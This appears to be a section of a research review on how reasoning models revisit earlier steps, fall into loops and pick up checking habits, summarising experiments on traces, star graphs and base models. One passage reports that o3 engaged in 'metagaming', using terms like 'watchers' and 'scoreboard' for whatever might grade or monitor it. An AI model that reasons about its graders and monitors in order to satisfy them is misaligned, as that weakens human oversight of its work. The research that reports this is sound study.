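A training experiment comes closer to testing whether the steps were needed. The researchers fine-tuned Nemotron3-Nano-30B on 300 of its own traces, each with half the steps removed. The model then used 488 tokens per MATH problem instead of 732 and still got 88% right. Token use therefore fell by a third, not by the 66% the abstract reports. A model can evidently learn to do without some of what it writes. However, these traces are only a few hundred tokens long, far shorter than those in which Long and colleagues counted rechecks, so they leave less room for repeated returns.

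### Hard problems and wrong answers

Hard problems may lead to both more returns and more wrong answers, which would explain part of the link between the two. The invented figures below illustrate how strong this effect can be.

| Problem | Share of the trace spent on review | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20% | 90% |
| Easy | 30% | 95% |
| Hard | 40% | 30% |
| Hard | 50% | 40% |

Traces with more review were more accurate on each problem, even though they look much less accurate when all problems are pooled. Subtracting each problem's average review and accuracy from the figures for its traces recovers the pattern within problems. On the hard problem, where the averages are 45% review and 35% correct, traces with 5 points more review than average were also 5 points more accurate.

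Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, made this correction with real traces. They had ten reasoning models attempt 300 competition mathematics problems and 198 graduate-level science questions, 16 times each. A language model labelled each passage as progress or review, where review means reading, checking, restating or undoing earlier material without moving forward. The review ratio is the share of a trace's characters in review passages. The researchers also analysed each model separately, which avoids the mixing of strong and weak models that complicated *ReasonOps*.

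Even among traces for the same question, shorter traces and those with a lower review ratio tended to be more accurate for most models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was an exception on mathematics, where its traces with more review were more often correct. The pattern was clearest on hard mathematics problems and mixed on easy ones, where some DeepSeek models did better with more review.

Difficulty can't explain these results, but an early slip still can, since it may lead both to more review and to a wrong answer.

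### Deleting failed branches

Feng and colleagues suspected that the real problem was the failed attempts that models review and retreat from. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet draw each trace as a graph and mark the steps that belonged to abandoned attempts. The failed-step fraction is

FSF = failed steps / all steps.

If a trace has 20 steps and 5 of them belong to abandoned attempts, the fraction is 0.25. A step counts as failed only if it belongs to an attempt the model abandoned, so a trace that goes straight to a wrong answer can have a fraction of zero.

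A lower fraction was associated with higher accuracy for all ten models in both mathematics and science. Neither length nor review ratio was related to accuracy this consistently. The researchers also generated 64 traces for each problem from the 2025 AIME and picked the one with the lowest fraction, which raised accuracy by roughly 5–13% compared with picking at random. This result shows only that the fraction is a good predictor, because picking a finished trace doesn't alter it. The researchers, however, describe it as causal evidence.

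Resampling gives some support to the idea that failed attempts do harm. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* searched correct traces on AIME problems for tangents, stretches where the chance of success drops sharply. They occurred in 18% of Qwen3-32B's correct traces and 41% of those from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. Those traces recovered, but the lower odds mean that many other continuations from the same point did not.

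For a direct test, Feng and colleagues edited 80 traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 160 from gpt-oss-120b, all ending in a wrong answer. They cut each trace at the end of a failed branch and had the model continue it eight times. They repeated this with the failed branch deleted, and again with the branch replaced by a short summary. The table shows how often the continuations reached the right answer.

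| Model | Branch | Branch kept | Branch deleted | Summary instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | First failed branch | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Last failed branch | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | First failed branch | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Last failed branch | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Deleting the branch raised accuracy by 8–14 points. In terms of the basic return s₀ → s₁ → s₂ → s₁ → s₃, the record of the failed attempt at s₂ did more harm than good in these traces, even though it rules out one route on the second visit to s₁. Feng and colleagues conclude that a failed attempt continues to bias a model even after the model has backed out of it.

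Summarizing the failed attempt helped DeepSeek-R1 almost as much as deleting it, so most of the harm seems to have come from the attempt's full text. For gpt-oss-120b, summarizing the first failed branch barely helped, which suggests that even a brief mention of a bad idea can keep the model close to it.

The experiment compared going back from a dead end with never having tried it. A model that has already followed a dead end can't delete it and can realistically only go back or continue, so the results don't show that going back is a mistake.

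The choice of traces also favours deletion. They all ended in wrong answers, so their failed branches are more likely than usual to have misled the model, and returning to an earlier point would tend to improve the odds of success. In a trace that ended correctly, the failed attempt may have led the model to the right method, as the wrong answer of 20 did in the hex problem, so deleting it could lower the chance of success.

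## Why some returns become endless loops

Feng and colleagues deleted failed branches only from traces that had reached an answer, right or wrong. A model in a verbatim loop never reaches one and stops only when it hits a length limit. This repetition is not useful, and researchers have reproduced some of its causes in small models.

### How often models loop

Pipis and colleagues ran nine open reasoning models on the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. Each model answered every problem 20 times at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1. The table shows how often the models looped at temperature 0.

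| Model | Source of its example traces | Responses that looped |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1 | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | DeepSeek-R1 | 37% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | DeepSeek-R1 | 54% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | QwQ-32B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | QwQ-32B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | (teacher of the two above) | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | o3-mini | 43% |
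| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | o3-mini, then reinforcement learning | 45% |

Every model looped less as the temperature rose. The results depend little on the exact threshold for counting repetition as a loop, as long as it is strict. When Pipis and colleagues used a looser threshold, counting any run of 10 units that appeared 10 times, QwQ-32B's looping rate rose from 4% to 49%, but nearly all the extra cases were harmless, such as reusing an algebraic expression.

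The most informative comparison is between OpenThinker3-1.5B and its teacher, QwQ-32B. A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities exactly would pick the same tokens at temperature zero and loop equally often. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses and QwQ-32B in 4%, so the student must have learned some of the probabilities wrongly. A 7-billion-parameter student with the same teacher looped a third as often as the smaller one, which suggests that the smaller model's limited capacity is part of the reason. No such comparison is possible for the R1-Distill models, because Pipis and colleagues did not test their teacher, DeepSeek-R1.

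Most models also looped more on harder problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of its attempts at the hardest third of the problems, compared with 13% for the easiest third. The Phi-4 models were the exception and looped more on easy problems. They often found the answer and then got stuck repeating that they would now present it in plain text, and they reached this point more often when the problem was easy. A hard next step can't have caused these loops, since the model had already solved the problem.

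To find out whether the student's loops were avoidable, Pipis and colleagues cut OpenThinker3-1.5B's trace on the letter-pairs problem where the final loop began, then had both the student and the teacher continue from there. At temperature zero, the student looped in all five continuations and the teacher in none. They then sampled 50 continuations from each model at temperature 0.7. GPT-5 found at least one key insight in 34 of the teacher's and 1 of the student's.

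### A graph with one hard step

In a real trace, nobody can list all the steps the model could take next or the probability the teacher would give each one. Pipis and colleagues therefore trained small models from scratch on an artificial task where both are known.

The model must write out a walk through a star graph from a start node to a goal. The start node leads to a central node, the root, from which five separate chains of nodes lead outwards, one of them ending at the goal. The model receives a shuffled list of all the connections, with nodes named by random numbers. At most nodes only one connection leads onwards, so the model just has to look it up. At the root there are five, and the right one depends on which chain ends at the goal, several connections away.

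The training examples are random walks that stand in for a teacher's reasoning traces. At every node, the walk moves one step towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumps back to the start with probability 0.3.

The first cause of loops is the imperfect learning described earlier, in which a student learns how often to go back but splits the remaining probability among steps that it can't tell apart. Pipis and colleagues call this risk aversion, although the model isn't weighing any risks. If the training examples go back with probability p and there are n such steps, going back becomes the single most likely choice when

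p > (1 − p)/n, or equivalently n > (1 − p)/p.

With p = 0.3, three candidates are enough. Even if the teacher went back only 10% of the time, ten indistinguishable candidates would make the student go back every time at temperature zero.

The trained model behaved much like this. With chains of four connections, it mostly bounced between the start and the root at temperature zero. It reached the goal in 5.5% of cases, compared with the 20% expected from picking a chain at random. With chains of only two connections, the model learned which chain to take and almost always reached the goal without looping. Its training walks still jumped back 30% of the time, so frequent returns in the training data caused loops only when combined with a step that the model failed to learn.

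### What a higher temperature repairs

Sampling at temperature T raises each of a model's probabilities to the power 1/T and then rescales them to add up to 1. The effect on risk aversion is easy to calculate for a student model that assigns a 30% probability to going back and 14% to each of five candidate steps, assuming that every wrong step leads to a dead end and then back to the same decision.

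| Temperature | Chance of going back | Chance of the right step | Average number of tries until the right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | never succeeds |
| 0.2 | 90% | 2% | 50 |
| 0.5 | 48% | 10% | 10 |
| 1 | 30% | 14% | 7 |
| 1 (teacher) | 30% | 70% | 1.4 |

A little randomness ends the infinite loop, because the student eventually picks something else. But even at temperature 1, the student needs five times as many tries as its teacher. Raising the temperature further hardly helps, because it moves all six options towards equal probability, so the right step's probability can never exceed one in six.

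Experiments on the star graph confirmed that randomness can't help if the model has nothing new to try. The first training walks always took the same chain again after jumping back. The model learned to do the same, so at higher temperatures its accuracy rose only to about chance. Pipis and colleagues then added exploration by having the training walks take a wrong chain on 20% of visits to the root. A model trained on these walks reached the goal 72% of the time at temperature 1, but its walks averaged 67.4 steps, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner.

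The OpenThinker3 students showed the same pattern on AIME problems. At higher temperatures they almost stopped looping but still wrote much longer responses than QwQ-32B. Pipis and colleagues therefore describe temperature as a stopgap. Response length is weaker evidence than the star graph, however, because a small model may need more text for other reasons, such as correcting its arithmetic.

### Going back to the same mistake

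A model can also loop while appearing to make progress. One AIME problem is to count the eight-digit numbers that use each of the digits 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. OpenThinker3-1.5B correctly worked out that the digits in the odd positions must add up to 18, and so must the digits in the even positions. It then set aside the last digit, which is in an even position, but still required the other three even positions to add up to 18. This would make the last digit 0, which is impossible. The model identified the contradiction, restarted the analysis and made the same mistake, then repeated this cycle about five more times.

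Pipis and colleagues reproduced this pattern in a version of the star graph with no hard step. The training walk picks one of the five chains at random, follows it to the end, and jumps back to the start if the goal isn't there. A model only has to learn to give each chain a 20% probability. In practice its probabilities were slightly off, and at temperature zero the model always takes the most likely chain, even if its lead is small.

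These errors persisted from one visit to the next. If they had changed randomly, the model would still have tried different chains. The same chain ranked first on 80% of consecutive visits to the root, so the model kept going down chains it had already found to be dead ends. It visited its most frequent chain an average of 11.8 times per walk and reached the goal only 44% of the time.

Copying from context can't fully explain why the model repeated its last choice. The second-ranked chain also stayed the same on 60% of consecutive visits, even though the model always picks the top-ranked one at temperature zero.

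Here a higher temperature did fix the problem. The model reached the goal about 99% of the time, and at temperature 1 its walks were almost as long as the teacher's (29.6 steps versus 29.9). The learned probabilities were nearly right, so a little randomness was enough to compensate for the errors.

Changing the training walks also worked. In one variant, each chain the walk had already tried became 10 percentage points less likely on later visits. A model trained on these walks never repeated a chain at temperature zero and always reached the goal. Distillation could use the same idea by choosing example traces in which the model tries something new after going back. Pipis and colleagues also suggest making the examples easier for small models to learn from.

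The two causes can combine, and the model may then become most likely to retry a chain that has already failed. In a graph with ten chains, the training walk took the right one half the time and each of four wrong ones 12.5% of the time. A student that can't tell the chains apart at first can recognize a wrong one after visiting it. It then gives that chain the 12.5% it had in training and splits the remaining 87.5% among the other nine, or 9.7% each, so the chain that has just failed is the most likely next choice. Pipis and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation for the average of 16.9 visits they observed to the most visited chain.

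All these star-graph results come from a corrected version of the work. Pipis and colleagues retrained the models because the originals had a bug in how they handled padding, the filler that brings training examples to equal length. Some details changed, but the main conclusions did not. The bug did not affect the experiments on real reasoning models.

### Loops in long calculations and puzzles

Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, built LoopBench, a benchmark of 700 tasks designed to provoke loops. Three of the seven kinds of task are calculations, such as long division or finding a square root to many decimal places. The other four are puzzles, such as the Tower of Hanoi and logical paradoxes. The researchers prompted the model to work through every step.

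Duan and colleagues distinguish numerical loops, which repeat digits, from statement loops, which repeat sentences. The next table shows the share of LoopBench tasks that led to each.

| Model | Numerical loops | Statement loops |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, base model | 20.6% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.0% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.4% | 4.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17.1% | 44.9% |
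| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 19.1% | 37.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 14.0% | 36.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, reasoning mode | 4.4% | 0.3% |

These rates are much higher than those on ordinary problems. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B looped on 62% of LoopBench tasks but only 2 of the 30 problems from the 2025 AIME.

Numerical loops were about as common in base models as in reasoning models, so training to reason is not their main cause. Statement loops, by contrast, were rare in base models and in models trained only to follow instructions. Some calculations repeat even when they are correct. For instance, a model that correctly writes out 1/7 as 0.142857142857... will repeat the same six digits many times. Duan and colleagues limited the tasks to 500 digits to tell a long calculation from an endless one.

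Duan and colleagues found no significant link between looping and a model's size, and conclude that limited capacity isn't the cause. Separating the two kinds of loop largely resolves the apparent conflict with Pipis and colleagues. Statement loops became rarer with size in both families in the table, but numerical loops did not, and in the Qwen3 family they became more common. Distillation doesn't fully explain looping either. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, another distilled model, had statement loops on only 6.3% of tasks, fewer than Qwen3-8B.

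### How a loop builds up

Duan and colleagues found that in statement loops from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, as in the loop about letter pairs, the meaning repeated before the wording did. They grouped the model's sentences into 200 clusters by their hidden states, as Minegishi and colleagues had done. The trace settled into a regular cycle through a few clusters before the wording began to repeat exactly. A trace can easily revisit a cluster once by chance, but a long, regular cycle is unlikely to arise that way.

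These loops typically began at an impasse, with the model writing that it couldn't solve the problem and then that it might try again. Duan and colleagues compared 50 traces that looped with 50 that didn't, and found that words such as "but" and "wait" were unusually frequent just before a loop began. The model also gave these words more attention, meaning more weight when computing the next token. They conclude that this concentration of attention drives the loop. But a stuck model would probably write "wait" more often whatever the cause, so the words may only be a symptom of being stuck.

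Once a loop has started, it tends to strengthen itself. Duan and colleagues found that most of the model's attention went to the first few tokens of the text and the most recent 128, a pattern they call V-shaped because it is high at both ends. In a loop, the recent tokens are all copies of the same passage. The model therefore bases its next token mainly on the repetition, so each copy makes another more likely. In deep loops, the hidden states for the same word in successive repetitions became nearly identical. Duan and colleagues only observed the attention pattern, so they haven't shown that a model with a different pattern would escape.

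Pipis and colleagues show that a small amount of training data can create this effect. They changed one in every thousand training walks so that it bounced between the start and the root forever. Early in a walk, the model was about as likely to go back as before, but the probability rose towards 1 as the loop continued. At temperature 0.2, the average number of jumps from the root back to the start rose from 6 to 34 in the version without exploration. Pretraining text probably includes some passages that repeat many times, and these could teach a language model to continue any repetition in its context.

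A loop in the context can trap even a stronger model. In the trace about divisibility by 22, the student eventually got past its contradiction but then fell into a second loop, listing the same sums of three digits over and over. QwQ-32B found the mistake in all five continuations when it took over at the contradiction, but it looped in all five when it took over at the second loop, possibly because its context by then contained a long stretch of confused, repetitive text. QwQ-32B may also have the same weakness as its student.

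### Detecting a loop early

If the meaning repeats before the wording does, software might be able to stop a trace before it wastes thousands of tokens. Duan and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish the hidden states of looping text from those of normal text, which it did with over 99% accuracy. Predicting a loop before it starts is harder. For this, they had the classifier give each sentence i a score, xᵢ, which is high if the sentence resembles looping text. The software then keeps a running total,

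Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − r),

where r is the average score in traces that don't loop. It raises an alarm when the total stays above a threshold for several sentences in a row. Suppose r is 1, the threshold is 2, and the total must exceed it for three sentences. Scores of 0.5, 3, 0, 2.5, 3 and 2 give totals of 0, 2, 1, 2.5, 4.5 and 5.5, so the alarm goes off at the sixth sentence. The isolated high score at the second sentence isn't enough.

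Across eight models, this method caught 64–76% of statement loops, on average 37 to 51 sentences before the wording began to repeat. It raised false alarms in 24–34% of the traces that did not loop. That rate would be a serious problem in ordinary use, where loops are much rarer than in the test set, although Duan and colleagues describe it as low. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the method caught 74% of loops with a 24% false-alarm rate. If 5% of that model's traces looped, only about one alarm in seven would be correct.

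In the false-alarm traces, the hidden states looked like those that precede a loop, but the model finished normally. A model can therefore repeat the same steps for a while without entering an endless loop.

### Repeated words in o3's reasoning

OpenAI's o3 shows a different kind of repetition. Its chains of thought sometimes contain strings such as "disclaim disclaim illusions", in which words recur without apparent meaning. These strings are much too short to count as loops under Pipis and colleagues' criterion, and the model gets out of them. Researchers disagree about which stage of training produced them.

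OpenAI first trained o3 by reinforcement learning to improve its capabilities and then gave it safety training. A researcher who studied o3's reasoning before the safety training reports, in a LessWrong comment on the post *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, that this kind of repetition was relatively infrequent at that stage compared with the final o3. A stronger claim elsewhere in the discussion is that safety training caused almost all of the repetition. Supporters point out that this training included supervised fine-tuning on chains of thought, so it could have changed their style directly.

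In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI examined versions of o3 from before any safety training. "Metagaming" is its term for reasoning about how a task is graded or monitored. The article does not attribute the repetition to safety training. It mentions "disclaim" and "illusions" only as examples of words that sometimes occur in degenerate reasoning.

The article does document a drift in vocabulary. As the capability training went on, o3 used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" more often, and increasingly used them to refer to whatever might be grading or monitoring it. This drift is separate from repetition, because a word with a new meaning can still play a part in the reasoning, and a reader who learns the meaning can follow it. The drift also began before the safety training, so the safety training can't have started it, though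 it could still have affected repetition.

Others in the discussion doubt that safety training is the main problem. They suggest that o3's strange text could come from a bug in the reinforcement learning, a poor starting point for it, or just a lot of it. One of them finds that o3's reasoning was harder to read than other models' even before the safety training. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's traces also contained repetition, although its training had no safety stage. Still, both sides think the repeated strings probably serve no purpose.

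Comparing o3 before and after its safety training is the right way to settle the question. The only such comparison suggests that this training made the repetition worse, but it is a comment based on an impression from reading traces, with no counts, and researchers outside the project can't examine the earlier versions. OpenAI did count how often the drifting words appeared at each stage. A similar count of repeated strings, using the same prompts throughout, would be much stronger evidence.

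### From loops to ordinary returns

Most returns never become loops, and studies of loops deliberately exclude them. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (2026), for example, labels a trace as looping only if its wording keeps recurring and it reaches the length limit. Restating something on purpose does not count, nor does repeating an equation and then finishing normally. The paper puts traces with too much reconsideration but no repeated wording in a separate category. A model's loop rate is therefore a poor measure of how often it returns to earlier steps.

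Imperfect learning can still explain some ordinary returns. In the star graph, the student went back to the root too often even at temperature 1, where it was no longer stuck. A real student could likewise re-check or start again more often than its teacher without getting stuck in a loop. Imperfect learning can amplify the teacher's habit of going back, but it can't explain where that habit came from, because the training walks already included jumps back. Pipis and colleagues note that models trained only to follow instructions loop much less than reasoning models, perhaps because their training examples rarely go back.

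Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026), in *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, analyse mathematically what makes a return productive. Their model attempts a problem repeatedly, with all its failed attempts still in the context. After each failure, it tries to identify the step that went wrong, which makes that step less likely in later attempts.

The benefit depends on how early the model can locate the error. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps, each with one right and one wrong option. There are about a million possible paths, so a model that guesses succeeds about once in a million attempts. Ruling out a complete attempt removes only one path, while ruling out a wrong first step removes half of them. Wolf and colleagues prove that if a model can often find the earliest error, the number of attempts it needs grows polynomially with the length of the solution instead of exponentially. A model that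 finds errors only in the second half is no more likely to get the first step right after 1,000 failures than it was at the start.

Their proof also assumes that the model never resumes from a step it has already identified as wrong. Otherwise, it could loop forever. This assumption can fail in practice. On the ten-chain star graph, visiting a wrong chain made the model more likely to choose that chain next. When the training walks made visited chains less likely choices, the loops disappeared. The student looking for multiples of 22 also failed to meet the proof's conditions. It identified the contradiction but not the faulty equation that led to it, so it repeated the equation in each new attempt. Even at temperature 1, it corrected the equation in only 21 of 50 continuations, while its teacher did so in 48.

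## What models do before reinforcement learning

In the star-graph experiments, students learned to go back because the researchers had added backward jumps to the training walks. A base model learns mostly from text that nobody wrote to teach this behavior. If it already checks results and abandons failing approaches, reinforcement learning can't be the original source of these habits. They may come from human writing, or from reasoning traces that a company mixed into the training text.

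### Reflection in base models

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) tested six base models on 500 competition mathematics problems and found that nearly all of them sometimes reconsidered their work. One of the six was DeepSeek-V3-Base, from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero. In a response about Pascal's triangle, it wrote the stage direction "awkward silence" and then "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." R1-Zero's base model was therefore already using "wait" this way before reinforcement learning.

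Liu and colleagues combined two detectors because each made mistakes alone. One searched for phrases such as "recheck" and "think again". They left out "wait" because it often appeared where the model wasn't reconsidering anything. In the other, GPT-4o-mini read the whole response. The phrase search alone would have counted "increase k and check again", which only means trying the next number.

Their figures still make reflection look common, because a question counted if at least one of eight responses to it contained reflection. By this measure, a model that reflected in 5% of its responses would show reflection on 34% of questions.

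The model families also used different phrases. Llama models often wrote "think again", while Qwen2.5 models tended to use phrases such as "re-evaluate", which never appeared in the DeepSeek models' responses. Every model was given the same questions, so the task can't explain the difference. Liu and colleagues suspect that it comes from differences in the pretraining data.

Counts that rely on a language model as judge can be far too high. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, had ten expert annotators agree on labels for 60 sentences from OLMo-3, a model with public training checkpoints. Some sentences came from the base model and some from a version after reinforcement learning. The annotators' labels implied that 1.3% of the base model's sentences were revisions, compared with 26.0% using one language model judge and 1.5% using another. The sample is small, but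 an error as large as the first judge's could make a rare habit look common.

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, began counting before the first step of reinforcement learning. In over a million traces from Qwen2.5 and Llama models, about 6.3% contained a change of strategy partway through, and the share did not grow with training. However, the prompts invited the models to reconsider, so 6.3% doesn't show how often they would do so unprompted.

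### Continuing a return and starting one

A model may be able to correct a mistake when prompted to recheck its work, yet rarely recheck it unprompted. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) mostly tests whether models can correct mistakes when prompted. Researchers at Essential AI took 40 checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-2, an earlier model in the OLMo series. They gave each checkpoint a chain of thought that led to a wrong answer, added "Wait," and let the model continue. Some of the mistakes were planted, and others were the model's own.

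With planted errors, the model recovered at least once in 231 of 240 combinations of checkpoint and dataset. With its own errors, it did so in 154 of 240. This test is easy to pass, because some of the datasets contained thousands of questions and a single right answer was enough, even if the model never mentioned the mistake.

With planted errors, accuracy rose with the logarithm of pretraining compute (an average correlation of 0.76). With the model's own errors, the average correlation with compute was only about 0.36 for accuracy but 0.72 for explicitly pointing out a mistake. The model apparently learned to point out mistakes before it could reliably correct them.

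The researchers also varied the trigger. Without one, later checkpoints still recovered from more planted errors, usually without mentioning them. With "Wait, I made a mistake", accuracy was much higher. Results for a plain "Wait," fell in between and fitted this formula:

accuracy = e × a + (1 − e) × b,

where e is the share of responses that explicitly mention a mistake, a is the accuracy when the prompt admits one, and b is the accuracy of silent recovery without a trigger. If e is 40%, a is 60% and b is 20%, accuracy is 36%. "Wait," thus helped mainly when it led the model to acknowledge the error.

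But the researchers supplied the word "wait", which typically begins a return to an earlier step. Kou and colleagues found that the finished 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 base model seldom wrote it on its own, only about once every 6,000 tokens (0.16 times per 1,000).

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Emergence to Control*, measured the gap between the two abilities more directly. The base model Qwen2.5-1.5B reflected in 0.6% of its own responses to MATH-500 problems. When they gave it the beginning of a trace by R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, cut just before the word "wait", it reflected 18.6% of the time. The distilled model reflected in nearly all its own responses.

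The borrowed text explains part of the rise. It may contain an error or an unfinished thought that needs checking, but it also has the chatty style of a reasoning model, and a base model tends to continue in that style. Zhu and colleagues also found that the base model's hidden states just before a reflection differed clearly from those at similar points without one. They interpret this as a latent ability to reflect. It could also mean that the model represents the kind of text in which "wait" comes next, which it must do to predict text.

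### Priming Llama with examples

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* tests whether such habits matter for later training. It covers four behaviours:

- verification, or checking a result
- backtracking, or abandoning an approach that isn't working
- subgoal setting, or breaking a problem into smaller steps
- backward chaining, or working back from the desired result

Only the first two normally involve a return. The task was Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

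After 250 steps of reinforcement learning, Qwen-2.5-3B, which showed the behaviours from the start, reached about 60% accuracy, while Llama-3.2-3B, which lacked them, reached about 30%. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model showed more of the behaviours but still little backtracking, so size did not make up for the difference between families.

The researchers then fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 Countdown traces before reinforcement learning, a step they call priming. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the traces with instructions to use particular behaviours. With priming, Llama's accuracy after reinforcement learning matched or exceeded Qwen's. Llama stayed at about 30–35% when the priming examples had an empty chain of thought or were padded with placeholder tokens to the length of the real traces, so the gain did not come from longer responses alone.

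Priming worked equally well when every example ended in a wrong answer. The examples may have taught Llama a way of searching, which reinforcement learning could then strengthen when it led to the target.

The experiment is good evidence that checking and backtracking help a model learn this game. It shows little about where Qwen's habits came from, because Llama got its habits from another language model.

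### What human writing could teach

Text that shows people returning to earlier steps is mostly unedited. Someone on a forum writes "let me check that" and then corrects a sign. A student's worked solution may end by substituting the answer back into the equation. A debugging log can contain the same test command ten times, with an edit before each run. To predict this text well, a model must assign high probability to a check after a suspicious result and to the test command after an edit. Pretraining strengthens these predictions whether or not the check helped the writer.

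It is uncertain how much of this text exists. The priming study used Qwen-2.5-32B to search 200,000 documents from the mathematical web collections OpenWebMath and FineMath for behaviours such as checking and backtracking. Both were infrequent even there, which would explain why base models rarely start a return by themselves. Llama's near-complete lack of the behaviours is harder to explain without knowing what it was trained on.

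The same researchers made two sets of documents from OpenWebMath, each 8.3 million tokens long, one with the four behaviours and the other with as little of them as possible. They continued Llama's pretraining on each set separately and then applied reinforcement learning. The model trained on the set with the behaviours improved about as much as Qwen, while the other improved little.

This shows that the content of pretraining text can determine whether a model later learns to search. However, Llama learned from partly synthetic reasoning, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of human writing. Qwen-2.5-32B rewrote every document as a question, a thought process and an answer, and for the first set it was also instructed to include the target behaviours.

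*Project Aletheia* (2026) describes a small fine-tuning comparison that isolates the effect of including dead ends in training traces. One version of a small model was trained on 496 traces in which a teacher model reached contradictions in logical satisfiability problems and recovered from them. The control version was trained on the same traces with the detours removed and the final answers unchanged. Only the first version ever detected and repaired a conflict, and its backtracking rate was just 5%.

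### Local patterns and shared steps

Pretraining text may explain why different chains of thought pass through the same steps. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) argue in *Why think step by step?* that step-by-step reasoning works because training text is local, meaning each document covers a few closely related things. A page about France names its capital, and a page about Paris describes the climate there, but few pages give the climate of "France's capital". A model can connect the two facts by first writing "Paris".

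In general, suppose a model has rarely seen A and C together but has often seen each with B. If A affects C only through B, then

P(C | A) = Σ P(C | B) P(B | A),

where the sum runs over the possible values of B. Reasoning through B adds no new facts about the world. It replaces one poorly learned relationship with two well-learned ones.

Prystawski and colleagues prove that reasoning through intermediate variables reduces systematic error when the variables form a chain and the training data contains only neighbouring pairs. Their proof assumes that the learner's estimates are biased towards treating every value as equally likely. Suppose each variable is 0 or 1 and matches its neighbour 90% of the time. The first and third variables then match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). A model that was never trained on those two together estimates 50%. If its estimate for neighbours is 82% instead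 of 90%, going through the middle variable gives about 70%, which is still too low but much closer to the correct figure.

They also trained small language models on samples from artificial networks of 100 variables. When each sample contained variables near each other in the network, writing out intermediate variables gave much better estimates for pairs the model had never seen together. Writing them out helped little when each sample contained nearly all the variables. When the samples grouped variables according to a different network, variables appeared together without influencing each other much, so the model had no reliable steps to chain together.

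The theory implies that if one idea connects many otherwise separate topics, chains between those topics should pass through it, though Prystawski and colleagues did not test this. For example, if five topics connect only through B, the chains between all ten pairs of topics should pass through B. B would then be a hub in a reasoning graph even though each chain visited it only once. In programming, documentation could be such a hub, since it mentions both the error message and the argument that fixes it.

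The theory doesn't explain returns nearly as well. Once the model has written "Paris", deriving it again adds nothing unless the first derivation may have been wrong. Prystawski and colleagues got better estimates by averaging over several sampled chains, because any one chain can pick an unusual intermediate value. Rechecking within a trace might serve a similar purpose, but it is not an independent sample, since the first answer is already in the model's context.

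### Reasoning traces in the training data

The strongest reason to doubt that base models learned to return to earlier steps from human writing is that many recent ones were also trained on reasoning models' traces. Companies often add a stage called mid-training between pretraining and reinforcement learning, with more mathematics, code and synthetic text, and may still call the result a base model. Traces can also get into the training data by accident when people post a model's output on the web.

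Kou and colleagues tracked how often models wrote the word "wait" across these stages. The table shows how often several base models wrote it on MATH-500 problems and how many problems they solved. Sampling settings vary between model families, so only large differences mean much.

| Base model | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B after pretraining | 0.04 | 0.1% |
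| OLMo-3 7B after mid-training | 4.03 | 35.7% |
| OLMo-3 7B, finished | 4.94 | 51.2% |
| MiMo-7B | 4.95 | 65.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.93 | 88.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0 | 66.5% |

During mid-training on data that included thinking traces, OLMo-3 went from writing "wait" about once every 25,000 tokens to about once every 250. MiMo's pretraining also included reasoning data. Either model's returns to earlier steps are therefore poor evidence about human writing.

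The comparison before and after mid-training has a weakness, because the earlier OLMo-3 checkpoint solved almost no problems, and a model that can't yet write a coherent solution has little to re-check. However, Qwen3-8B's base model solved two-thirds of the problems without writing "wait", so mathematical ability alone doesn't produce the word.

The checks that OLMo-3 inherited were not empty phrases. Kou and colleagues gave its finished base model partial solutions with and without a planted arithmetic error. "Wait" followed within two sentences in 47.1% of the cases with an error and 19.9% of those without. A standard measure of how well a signal separates two situations is

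d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a probability into a position on the normal curve. Here z is −0.073 for the hits and −0.845 for the false alarms, so d′ is 0.77. A word that appeared at random would score 0. The base model had thus learned something about when to check, before any reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning seldom introduced the word "wait" where the base model lacked it. In 17 of 18 training runs, "wait" stayed below one in 20,000 tokens, though accuracy over all 18 runs rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points. The exception was a Qwen3-4B base model, which wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens before training and about once in 3,400 afterward. Kou and colleagues suspect that the habit was latent in that model, whose pretraining included a stage with extra synthetic and reasoning text.

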